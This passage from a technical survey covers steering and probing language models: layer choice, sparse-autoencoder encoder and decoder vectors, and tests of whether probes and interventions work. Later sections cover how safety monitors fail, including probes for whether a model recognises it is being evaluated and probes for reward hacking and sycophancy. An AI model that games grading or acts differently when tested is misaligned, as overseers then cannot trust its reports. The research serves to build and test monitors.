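The best layers for steering were between 48% and 74% of the way through each network, while the best layers for reading ranged from 29% to the end. Wang and colleagues say that choosing a layer by its best reading can make steering 26 times weaker. That figure compares steering Qwen toward joy at four layers at once, which raised the classifier's joy score by 0.55, with steering at layer 27 alone, which raised it by 0.02. Steering at layer 18 alone raised the score by 0.15, so the gap between single layers is about sevenfold. Even that ratio is uncertain, because the effect at layer 27 was indistinguishable from zero.

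Layers that were easier to read tended to be easier to steer. The correlation across layers was between 0.36 and 0.55 in the three models, even though the best layer for reading and the best layer for steering were 7 to 10 layers apart. The researchers had planned to count the result as a dissociation if the correlation was below 0.30 or the two best layers were at least five layers apart. All three models met only the second condition.

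They explain the gap by the point at which a model's next word is determined. In Qwen, the word for the target emotion typically entered the 50 most likely next tokens at layer 23. Later layers can still turn a push made before then into different wording. No later layer can process a push at layer 27, which is Qwen's last because layers are numbered from 0.

To predict the best steering layer, the researchers multiplied a measure of readability by a measure of how many layers remained. They fitted the formula's two thresholds separately for each model. Its prediction was exactly right for Qwen and one layer off for Phi-4, but nine layers off for MiniCPM. Pushing MiniCPM toward joy had no detectable effect at four layers, which makes the location of its steering peak less certain.

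In Srivastav's language experiments, the effective layers depended on the model, the pair of languages and the direction of the switch, which is a reason not to assume that the middle-to-late layers are always the effective ones. In Qwen 3.5-2B, switching from English to Chinese worked best in layers 17 to 23 of 24, while switching from Chinese to English worked across a much wider range.

The choice of layer could have affected some of the other failures. Galeone and colleagues could detect fake entities from layer 5 on but steered along the cautious direction only at layers 20 to 25, and Walsh and Barkett tested a single layer. Layer choice is less likely to explain the medical errors, because Liu also steered up to five layers at once and, in a second model, tried layers from 5 to 18. It cannot explain the differences Sadeghi and Becker measured between probe directions and mean-difference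 directions, since they compared the two at the same layer.

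## Sparse autoencoders and other methods that learn two directions per concept

A probe or a mean difference gives researchers one vector per concept, and they have to decide whether to use it for both detection and steering. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns two vectors for each concept it finds, one that reads the concept from the hidden state and one that writes it back. Researchers train the SAE on unlabeled hidden states, then work out what its thousands of features represent.

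### How an SAE computes a feature

Feature i has an encoder vector eᵢ and a decoder vector dᵢ. The SAE first computes the feature's activation,

zᵢ = σ(eᵢ·h + bᵢ),

where bᵢ is a constant and σ sets low values to zero. It then rebuilds the hidden state as a sum of decoder vectors,

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + c,

where c is a constant vector. Training minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ, plus a penalty that keeps most activations at zero. There are usually several times as many features as dimensions. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B, for example, has 16,384 features for hidden states of 2,304 numbers.

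In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) describe an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. They cite Haufe and colleagues' work on filters and patterns as a reason to represent each feature by its decoder vector. For fixed feature activations z, the decoder that reconstructs the hidden states h with the smallest error is Cov(h, z)Cov(z)⁻¹, which is Haufe's formula for several scores, with z as the scores. A decoder vector, unlike a mean difference, therefore leaves out what the other active features already explain.

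Steering also relies on the decoder vector. To set feature f to a chosen value α, Jørgensen and Hansen replace its activation, rebuild the hidden state, and add back the part of h that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. The result is

h + (α − z_f)d_f,

so the encoder vector affects only the size of the push.

### Why the two vectors separate

Suppose a network writes two features along the unit vectors d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. An encoder needs e₁ = (1, −0.75) and e₂ = (0, 1.25) to read both features exactly, by the same calculation as for (1, 0) and (1, 1) earlier.

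| Content of the text | Hidden state | Feature 1 read with d₁ | Feature 1 read with e₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Feature 2 at strength 3 | (1.8, 2.4) | 1.8 | 0 |
| Both | (3.8, 2.4) | 3.8 | 2 |

If the SAE read feature 1 with d₁, the second text would activate it at 1.8 even though the feature is absent, and the reconstruction would be (3.6, 2.4) instead of (1.8, 2.4). If the SAE wrote feature 1 with e₁, it would reconstruct the first text as (2, −1.5) instead of (2, 0). No single vector can do both jobs exactly, because the encoder vector must give zero for the overlapping feature and the decoder vector must reproduce the state.

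In this example, each encoder vector has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its decoder vector. For two features that overlap with cosine c, this similarity is √(1 − c²), which falls as the overlap grows.

A threshold can also prevent false activations, without tilting the encoder. If σ set all values below 2 to zero, d₁ would correctly give zero for the second text, but it would also miss feature 1 whenever its strength was below 2. A trained encoder can combine a smaller tilt with a threshold.

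When there are more features than dimensions, linear readers can't recover all of them exactly. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an encoder with one linear map followed by one nonlinearity, such as a threshold, still can't recover every combination of active features, even when few enough are active that a slower search could identify them. The readings before the threshold all depend on the same few dimensions, so they can't vary independently. The paper proposes choosing the encoder separately from the decoder. On GPT-2 activations, encoders with an extra layer produced more interpretable features than a standard SAE. Such an encoder doesn't read a feature along a single direction, although the decoder still writes it along one.

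### Measured cosines

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on text embeddings, which summarise a whole document in one vector. For an SAE with 9,216 features, trained on 153,000 abstracts of machine learning papers, the mean cosine similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors was 0.57, an angle of about 55 degrees. Each pair started out parallel, so the gap arose during training. Features that overlapped more with their nearest neighbour tended to have lower cosines, as the two-feature example predicts, but the correlation was slight. An encoder must avoid interference from many features, not just the nearest neighbour.

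Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured the same quantity in language models. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, the average for Gemma-2-9B was about 0.8 in most layers and about 0.55 in early ones. In Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama-3.1-8B, the average was substantially lower at every depth. The two collections differ in dictionary size, training, and underlying model, so the comparison doesn't show that Llama's concepts overlap more.

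### What each vector reveals

Liu and Deng use the two vectors to interpret a feature without running the model on any text. Besides its output vectors, a language model has an embedding vector for each input token. Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by the embedding vectors shows which input tokens should activate the feature. Multiplying its decoder vector by the output vectors shows which next tokens it should promote. They call a feature semantic on the input or output side if its top tokens on that side are similar in spelling and in embedding and stand out clearly from the rest of the vocabulary.

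Gemma uses the same vectors for embedding and output, and the encoder and decoder vectors gave similar results. The share of semantic features was high in the first layers, lower in the middle and high again near the end. Llama-3.1-8B uses separate vectors for embedding and output, and there the encoder and decoder results differed. The share measured from encoder vectors was very high in the earliest layers and negligible after the first third of the network. The share measured from decoder vectors started near zero and rose to over 50% in the last layer. Many of Llama's early features recognise particular tokens, but someone who looked only at decoder vectors could conclude that these features have no clear meaning.

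Liu and Deng tested the decoder side by setting features to zero, which subtracts zᵢdᵢ from the hidden state. They chose 100 semantic features per layer and measured each one on the text that activated it most. Removing a semantic feature changed the model's score for that feature's top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing a feature with an equally long decoder vector but no coherent tokens changed that score by at most 0.13. Effects on ordinary text are probably smaller, since the test used each feature's strongest activation.

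This ablation can't test claims about the encoder, because it removes what the feature adds to the model's activations without showing which inputs activate the feature. To test those claims, a researcher would have to edit the text and check whether the feature's activation changes.

Some decoder vectors affect the model without promoting any recognisable token. Liu and Deng also projected decoder vectors onto the attention heads of the next layer and found features that change which earlier tokens a head attends to. Removing one of these features typically changed the head's attention at least 43 times as much as removing a comparison feature.

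### The alignment score

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, argue that standard training leaves the relation between the two vectors too loose. Their alignment score is the dot product

aᵢ = eᵢ·dᵢ.

Steering with a feature by adding αdᵢ to the hidden state raises the feature's own reading, before the threshold, by αaᵢ, where aᵢ is the score. The reading rises by α when the score is 1. It doesn't change when the score is 0, so a researcher could steer with a feature while its own detector registered nothing.

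In SAEs for Pythia 70M, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the alignment scores formed two clusters, with many features near 1 and a substantial share near 0. Brzozowski and Chung consider the features near 0 uninterpretable artefacts of training. In a separate SAE, the score had a correlation of 0.65 with how closely a feature matched one in a larger SAE. Its correlation with how well a language model could explain the feature was 0.32, so the score only weakly predicts whether a feature makes sense to people.

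Their training method fixes the score at 1 for every feature, because a feature that reconstructs a state perfectly on its own must have that score. In that case h = (e·h)d, and taking the dot product of both sides with e gives e·d = 1. Among SAEs with 4,096 features, the constraint reduced the share of features that never activate from about 20% to nearly zero. Reconstruction improved at every sparsity level tested, and SAEs trained from different random starting points agreed more closely.

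On a test of removing a misleading attribute, such as gender, from a profession classifier, the constraint helped consistently in Pythia 160M. In Gemma 2 2B, standard training did slightly better when each text activated about 110 features or fewer, and aligned training did better above that. These experiments covered two small models and did not measure steering.

Fixing the dot product does not make the two vectors parallel. In the two-feature example, e₁·d₁ is 1, but the cosine similarity is only 0.8. Any encoder vector of the form (1, t) has a dot product of 1 with d₁, so training can still adjust t to reject other features. The constraint rules out only encoders that fail to respond to their own decoder vector.

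Weight tying, an older design, is a much stronger constraint because it uses one vector for both roles. When Brzozowski and Chung tested it, fewer features were inactive, but reconstruction was worse. This fits the argument from overlap that O'Neill, Wu and colleagues had used in favour of separate vectors. The evidence therefore supports coupling the two vectors but not merging them.

### Input features and output features

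A feature's encoder vector shows what activates it, and its decoder vector is what the SAE adds to the hidden state to represent it. Neither is the gradient of a behaviour, so neither determines how later layers will respond to a change along it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measured this response directly and found that the features that activate on a concept are seldom the ones that make a model express it.

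They begin by multiplying a feature's decoder vector by the model's output vectors and listing the 20 tokens it promotes most. To compute the input score, they take up to 100 sentences that activate the feature and find the token with the highest activation in each. The score is the share of those tokens that appear in the list.

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and boost the feature strongly. They then take the highest-ranked token from the list and compute

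P = (1 − r/V)p,

where r is the token's rank among all possible next tokens, p is its probability, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the boost minus P without it. Because the vocabulary is so large, the first factor is close to 1 for any likely token, so the score is roughly the increase in probability.

Two features of Gemma 2 2B show the difference. A feature in layer 8 activates on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering did not produce the word. Strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary", but did not make it talk about the concept. A feature in layer 22 promotes "hair", with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with this feature at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

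Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of each network mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and in between both scores were low. The few features that scored high on both often promoted words that commonly accompany the top token. For example, a feature for "contact" made the model repeat "lenses".

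A feature with a low output score may still affect attention in the next layer, as some of Liu and Deng's features do, or influence the output in ways that the list of 20 tokens doesn't capture.

### Steering after selecting by output score

Dropping features with low output scores improved steering. Without selection, 20-token continuations contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's list. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4. Part of the gain comes from the later layers, but selecting among features from those layers alone still raised the average from 0.8 to about the same range. This test favours the output score because the test and the score measure the same tokens.

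AxBench, where SAE features had done poorly, is a more independent test because a language model grades whole replies. The table gives scores out of 2 for Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All SAE features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
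| ReFT-r1, as AxBench reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, as AxBench reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement by comparing their selected features with AxBench's published scores. Their own rerun of the baseline scored higher than the published one, which they attribute to different instructions or an unstable grader. Compared with that rerun, selection raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. AxBench also pairs each concept with one feature, so dropping a feature drops its concept. The selected features are therefore scored on an easier set of concepts than the other methods were. Selection by output score is a good way to tell which features will steer, but it doesn't provide a feature for a concept that lacks one.

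### Better ways to choose features

Jørgensen and Hansen avoided part of this problem by searching for a suitable feature for each concept. They used posts from Stack Exchange, where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They counted a feature as present in a post if it was active on enough of the post's tokens, and matched features to tags by how accurately the features predicted the tags. They then removed features with very low output scores and kept the 50 best matches. With a separate steering strength for each feature, SAEs scored almost as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, on AxBench's measure, but below prompting.

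Features chosen only for detecting the tag also steered toward it surprisingly well. This suggests that some earlier failures came from bad labels, which language models had generated from a feature's top activations, rather than from a conflict between detection and steering. But this result, too, applies only to the concepts with the best matches.

Other methods combine many features into one steering vector, usually by ranking them on how differently they activate in positive and negative examples. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested whether the 100 top-ranked features are the best set. They built 32 alternative sets, each with the top 50 features and another 50 drawn at random from ranks 50 to 150. Some of these sets steered better than the original top 100, although a few would be expected to do so by chance.

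SAEs often split one concept into several similar features, and only some of these rank highly. Liu and colleagues therefore add features whose decoder vectors resemble those of the top-ranked features, giving less weight to less similar vectors. The average success rate rose in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking method, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points, with a median of about 1.2.

The arrangement of decoder vectors also helps predict how hard a feature is to steer. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured the smallest push along each feature that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points, and compared it with the feature's average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours. Features with closer neighbours needed smaller pushes. At layer 20, the rank correlation was −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B and −0.29 in Gemma 2 2B. The correlation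 was about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and disappeared at the deepest layer tested in Gemma 2 2B.

Khan and colleagues' explanation is that a push along one decoder vector also pushes its neighbours, in proportion to their cosine similarity. That holds if later layers read features along directions close to the decoder vectors. If they instead used exact readers, such as e₁ and e₂ in the two-feature example, a push along d₁ would not change the reading of feature 2. The correlation is some evidence that later layers don't separate overlapping features perfectly. It may also mean that crowded features steer less precisely, but the study did not measure side effects.

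Statistical scores can be very poor predictors of the effect of a single feature. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examines the directions with the largest coefficients relating activations to the model's answer. At the median, the coefficient was about 130 to 400 times as large as the effect of steering along the direction. It also had the wrong sign for 21–50% of the pairs tested, where guessing would give 50%. The steering was weak, changing the answer's probability by less than 0.1% at the median, so stronger steering could have different effects.

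### Encoding–decoding pairs in image networks

Research on image networks has developed its own methods for learning two directions per concept, and its terms are the reverse of those used for SAEs. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) describe a network as encoding a concept when it writes the concept into the hidden state and decoding it when it reads the concept out. An SAE's encoder reads the hidden state and turns it into features.

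| Role | Name in SAE research | Name used by Doumanoglou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the concept from the hidden state | Encoder vector | Decoding direction, or filter |
| Writes the concept into the hidden state | Decoder vector | Encoding direction, or signal direction |

Their method works on the hidden states of image patches and, like an SAE, needs no concept labels. It learns linear detectors that sort the patches into clusters, with each patch belonging to only a few, and doesn't try to reconstruct the hidden states as an SAE does. The detectors' weights are the reading directions. Building on Haufe's covariance formula, the method estimates a writing direction for each detector from patches that contain the concept. A constraint ties the two directions together during training.

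The method also uses the network's later layers. Another training term, called uncertainty region alignment, matches cases where the detectors are uncertain about a concept with cases where the network is uncertain about its prediction. Unlike reconstruction alone, this favours concepts that influence the output.

Doumanoglou and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data with known directions, and it recovered the true pairs. Nobody knows the true directions in real networks, so there the researchers compared the detectors with human annotations of what each image region shows. They also tested whether pushing hidden states along the writing directions changed predictions more than pushing them along random directions. The detectors were often much easier to interpret than those from standard methods such as principal component analysis.

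Doumanoglou and colleagues use the pairs to calculate how much each concept in each patch of an image contributes to a prediction. They call the result a concept contribution map. For each patch, they multiply the amount of the concept in the patch by the effect of one unit of the concept on the score for a class, such as "boat". They get the amount from the reading direction and the effect from the writing direction.

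The two-feature example shows why the calculation needs both vectors. Suppose a patch has the hidden state (3.8, 2.4), which contains feature 1 at strength 2 and feature 2 at strength 3. If the network computes a class score with the weights (2, −1), the score is 5.2.

| Vectors used | Contribution of feature 1 | Contribution of feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount from e, effect from d | 4 | 1.2 | 5.2 |
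| Both from e | 5.5 | −3.75 | 1.75 |
| Both from d | 7.6 | 1.68 | 9.28 |

Only the first row adds up to the class score. Using the reading direction for both numbers makes feature 2 appear to count against the class, although adding more of it raises the score. The sum is exact here because the class score is linear and the two features account for the whole hidden state. In earlier layers, researchers can replace the class weights with the gradient of the score, but the contributions are then approximate.

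## How to test a monitor and how to test an intervention

Using separate vectors to detect and control a concept doesn't guarantee that either one works. A monitor has to respond to the concept itself rather than to whatever usually accompanies it. An intervention has to change the intended behaviour through the chosen direction, not through the disturbance that a push in any direction would cause.

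### Equal accuracy, different measurements

A small example from Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows why accuracy can't validate a monitor. Let T be 1 for texts with the target concept and 0 for the others. Let N be 1 or 0 for a nuisance, a different attribute that may be correlated with the target. In restaurant reviews, T could be praise for the service and N praise for the food. Compare a probe that scores T with one that scores T + αN, where α is between 0 and 1. For α = 0.5, the scores are:

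| Service | Food | T | T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Bad | 0 | 0 |
| Bad | Good | 0 | 0.5 |
| Good | Bad | 1 | 1 |
| Good | Good | 1 | 1.5 |

Both probes rank every review with good service above every review with bad service, so both have an AUROC of 1. But if someone rewrites only the sentence about the food, T stays the same and T + 0.5N changes by 0.5. AUROC doesn't provide what psychometricians call discriminant evidence, which is evidence that a measure ignores related constructs.

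Klein's test makes such edits to real texts. Nuisance sensitivity is the average change in a probe's score when an edit flips only the nuisance, divided by the average gap in score between texts with and without the concept. It is 0 for the probe T and α for the probe T + αN. A value of 1 means the nuisance moves the score as much as the concept does.

Klein trained many linear probes on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using training sets in which target and nuisance agreed in 90% of texts. The table shows the range of nuisance sensitivity among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best:

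| Target | Nuisance | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment about service | Sentiment about food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | First-person wording | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative product review | Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

Two language models screened the edits and rejected those that also changed the target. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, changed the scores by a median of only 0.01 to 0.06.

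AUROC did not reliably predict a probe's nuisance sensitivity. The rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings. Checking that a probe responds to its target didn't help either. The restaurant probes with nearly the best AUROC all responded fully to edits about the service, but their sensitivity to edits about the food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

The main cause was the training data. First-person wording is about equally common in negative and positive product reviews, but probes relied on it when Klein selected training texts in which it accompanied negative sentiment. When target and nuisance were independent in the training data, the net sensitivity of the most accurate probes fell to within 0.08 of zero in every setting except the restaurant reviews, where it was still as high as 0.28 in Qwen. The hidden states represent the two sentiments along overlapping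 directions (cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.83), so balanced data alone may not separate them.

Choosing a probe by its AUROC on texts where target and nuisance disagree is an easier safeguard, because it needs labels for the nuisance but no edited texts. For surgeons and nurses in Qwen, it lowered nuisance sensitivity from 0.22 to 0.13. Adding probes trained after removing the nuisance direction lowered sensitivity to 0.03 and AUROC by 0.002. A probe that computes T + 0.5N, where T is the target and N is the nuisance, would also pass this check, even though it responds to the nuisance. If T is good service and N is good food, a review with good service and bad food scores 1, and the reverse scores 0.5. That gap is half what it would be for T alone, so the probe would make more mistakes in noisy data.

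In the same check, when the training data linked toxicity to mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people, the most accurate toxicity probes usually ranked harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither.

Klein describes passing these tests as necessary evidence for a monitor, but it doesn't establish validity. Each test covers only one nuisance that someone had identified. Some edits also changed more than they should have. Two other language models flagged 12–22% of the accepted negation edits as altering the opinion or a fact, or breaking the text.

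### Directions that depend on the prompt

The researcher's own wording can also introduce a nuisance. To detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested, several groups have used the mean difference between prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that describe ordinary use. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, paired each of six ways of announcing an evaluation with each of six ways of describing ordinary use, which gave 36 directions computed from the same task text.

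Changing the wording could reverse the conclusion about whether larger models recognise evaluations better. Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, recognition appeared to improve with size when measured with 21 of the 36 directions, and to worsen with the other 15. The correlation with the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, which includes the conflicting results that two published studies had reported. Two directions from different wordings had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, while two from the same wording but different tasks had a similarity of 0.9995.

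Noël divided the variance of the probe scores among its sources, using a method from psychometrics called generalizability theory. Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of it. A much larger part came from the interaction between model and wording, meaning that different wordings put the models in different orders. If researchers average over k wordings and n sets of test items, the reliability of the ranking is

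σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘᵥ/k + σ²ₘᵢ/n + σ²ᵣ/kn),

where σ²ₘ is the variance between models, σ²ₘᵥ and σ²ₘᵢ are the interactions of model with wording and with items, and σ²ᵣ is the remainder. With one wording and one set of items, reliability was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. Neither reaches the conventional standard of 0.80. Noël estimates that about nine wordings would be enough if models really differ as much as published scores suggest.

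These figures come from four models. In two other model families, differences between models again accounted for little of the variance, but the exact numbers differed. The figures also concern comparisons between models. A team that monitors one model doesn't need to rank it against others, but it does need a direction that works on unfamiliar prompts. It should therefore test the monitor on new wordings, not only on new tasks with the wording used to build it.

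### Format instead of concept

Another problem with the test set for evaluation awareness was that its evaluation examples were multiple-choice questions, while its other examples were real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also built directions without any information about evaluation by giving the difference between each pair of prompts a random sign before averaging. On average, these directions reached 70–116% of the published scores, depending on the model and prompt format. Researchers should therefore compare a monitor's score with this kind of baseline as well as with chance.

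Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied a more extreme case in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three datasets, meant to represent deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. (Abductive reasoning looks for the best explanation of some observations.) At layer 32 of 40, a probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. The researchers then removed everything in the hidden states that they could predict linearly from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance.

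Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the probe detected only format, but their experiment can't establish this because each type of reasoning came from a single dataset. Removing the dataset's identity also removes the label, so accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model had represented the three types perfectly. The experiment shows that the original 100% accuracy is not evidence for a representation of reasoning types, but it doesn't rule one out. To tell whether the probe detects format or reasoning type, researchers would need several datasets for each type and would have to test the probe on datasets not used to train it.

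### Controls for steering

Adding a random direction may also change a behaviour, so a change alone doesn't show that the chosen direction matters. Sahoo and colleagues compared a direction for steering between reasoning types with 20 random directions of the same length. The chosen direction scored 40.0% on their measure of recovered accuracy, and the random ones averaged 31.7%. The reported p-value of 0.286 means that five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the chosen one. With only 20 comparisons, the lowest possible p-value is 0.048, so this test could have detected only a very consistent advantage.

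A random direction of equal length is a weak control. Many directions hardly affect a model's output, so a random push may fail simply because it disturbs the model less than the intervention does. Researchers can instead scale the random direction until its side effect on unrelated text matches the intervention's, as Sadeghi and Becker did in their abstention experiment. If the random direction still fails, this rules out the explanation that any equally disruptive push would work, provided that disruption on the unrelated text is similar to disruption on the task.

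In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) compared steering with the mean difference to steering with both kinds of random direction and with directions computed after shuffling the labels. Shuffling tests whether the texts and the procedure would produce a steering effect even without the concept. The mean difference did substantially better than all three controls across four models and seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy.

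Comparison directions made from the same texts can be less neutral than they look. *SteerCheck* (2026) warns that directions made with random signs can remain aligned with the target, though it does not consider this enough to invalidate them. The algebra explains why. Suppose that the difference between each pair of texts consists of a shared part of length m and an independent remainder of length r. After random sign flips, the average of n differences typically has a shared part of length m/√n and a remainder of length r/√n. More pairs shrink both equally, so the typical cosine similarity with the shared direction stays near

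m / √(m² + r²),

which is also the cosine for a single pair.

In Noël's own prompts, the direction from a single pair has a cosine of 0.99 with the full direction, so randomly flipping signs would usually leave the full direction nearly unchanged or reverse it. In one of the published datasets that Noël reanalysed, the single-pair cosine is only 0.14, so random signs remove most of the alignment. Researchers should measure this cosine before they rely on the random-sign control.

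### Strength and sign

If a direction controls a concept, steering more strongly along it should have a larger effect, at least until the text breaks down, and steering the opposite way should reverse the effect. General damage to the model should not produce this pattern. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) tested for the pattern by steering an OLMo model's stories toward and away from social events at six strengths, with 100 matched random seeds for each condition.

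| Strength | Random direction, compared with no steering | Toward social, compared with random | Away from social, compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −6.6 points | +23.7 points | −17.8 points |
| 32 | −7.8 points | +33.9 points | −24.9 points |

Steering with the random direction reduced social events. Compared with no steering, the chosen direction at strength 16 therefore raised them by 17.1 points when pushed upward and lowered them by 24.4 when pushed downward. A researcher who compared only the downward push with no steering would have credited the direction with an effect that came partly from disturbing the model. The paper used a single random direction, so it can't show how much the effects of random directions vary.

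### Side effects on other abilities

Even a direction that passes these controls may do too much harm elsewhere. Raj chose steering strengths under an explicit limit on lost capability. A strength α was acceptable only if

Lₖ(α) ≥ −ε

for each of three benchmarks k, covering academic knowledge, science questions and common sense. Lₖ(α) is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy, and ε is the permitted loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. From the acceptable strengths, Raj took the one with the largest effect on the behaviour, fixed it, and tested it on new questions.

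The effects on behaviour ranked similarly in the old and new data, with a rank correlation of 0.945, but the chosen settings met the capability limit less reliably. With a limit of 1 point, only 37.5% of them passed both tests again, compared with 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5 points. One point is 12 to 15 questions on these benchmarks, so chance probably explains some of the failures.

Raj used mathematics problems and ordinary text prediction to test abilities outside the three benchmarks, and found that some settings that met the limit still damaged those abilities. Off-target tests can therefore rule out only the kinds of damage they measure.

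### Addition and ablation

Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient for a behaviour, and ablating it tests whether it is necessary. The results can differ because a network may have several routes to the same output. Suppose that two signals influence refusal:

| The model refuses if | Add signal 1 when neither is present | Ablate signal 1 when both are present |
|---|---|---|
| Either signal is present | It starts refusing | It keeps refusing |
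| Both signals are present | It still complies | It stops refusing |

In the first row, signal 1 is sufficient but not necessary, so it would look irrelevant if we tested it only by ablation. The same would happen in the second row if we tested it only by addition, because there it is necessary but not sufficient.

An experiment described on an online forum proposes ablation as a standard check for safety probes. Its author tested mean differences and logistic regression weights for refusal and sycophancy in several model families. Adding the directions changed the behaviour in every case, but ablating them often didn't:

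| Behaviour and model | Ablating the mean difference | Ablating the probe weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Llama-3 | Less refusal | Less refusal |
| Refusal, Gemma-2 | 3 points more refusal | Less refusal |
| Sycophancy, Llama-3 | Less sycophancy | No effect |
| Refusal, Mistral-7B | Failed | Failed at 3 of 4 training checkpoints |

The author attributes the mean difference's failures to confounds such as formality or length, and proposes removing the main direction of variation within the classes, computing the mean difference again, and measuring its cosine similarity with the original. If the cosine is at least 0.80, the team keeps the original direction; otherwise, it uses the corrected one. The team then ablates the chosen direction and accepts it as a cause only if the behaviour falls and the 95% confidence interval for the change excludes zero. For refusal in Gemma-2, the cosine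 was 0.54, and ablating the corrected direction lowered refusal by 17 points.

The rule was right in all 22 cases, but the author had set the threshold using those same cases. None of them had a cosine between 0.55 and 0.92, so any threshold in that gap would have worked just as well. The author is least confident that a threshold of 0.80 will work for behaviours other than refusal and sycophancy. A team may not need the threshold, since it is only used to choose which of two directions to ablate, and the team could ablate both.

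The author also points out that other parts of the network may restore what the ablation removed. A null result therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the direction. The check is most informative when ablating the direction changes the behaviour but ablating random directions doesn't.

### Three levels of claim

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question, about association, intervention and counterfactuals. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply them to research on the internals of language models, with refusal as their example:

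| Level | Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A probe predicts refusal from one layer | Refusal is decodable there | That layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Editing the layer changes the refusal rate | The edit changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | A particular edit would have made the model refuse a particular prompt | The edit would have caused refusal in that case | The same edit works for other prompts |

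Evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher one.

Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a counterfactual claim, because it concerns what would have happened on a particular input. If ablation lowers refusal by an average of 10 points, some refusals depended on the direction, but the average doesn't identify which. Researchers can check by running the same prompt with and without the edit, whereas doctors can't both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated. Researchers still have to specify what stays fixed, because letting later layers respond to the ablation measures a different effect than holding those layers at their original values.

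In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The figure depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes". They attribute the problem to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

### Monitors in use

A monitor only needs a signal that is associated with the concept wherever the team will use it. The signal may be an effect of the concept, as with other reflective indicators. Liu's probe for wrong medical answers helped decide which answers to trust, although steering with the same kind of direction didn't correct them.

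The forum author is right that a probe without a causal role may be reading a confound and could fail without warning. Ablation checks for this only indirectly, because a direction can influence behaviour and still respond to a nuisance variable. Nuisance edits and new data sources test the monitor's readings directly. A causal role might make a monitor more robust to new conditions, but a team would have to test that too.

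Companies have practical reasons to use such monitors. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* explains in its summary of work on jailbreak detection that a probe needs almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. In that work, combining probes with separate classifiers reduced both computation and errors. The interpretability company Goodfire has built probes for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is graded instead of doing the task. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents these probes as a way to detect reward hacking in real time and at scale.

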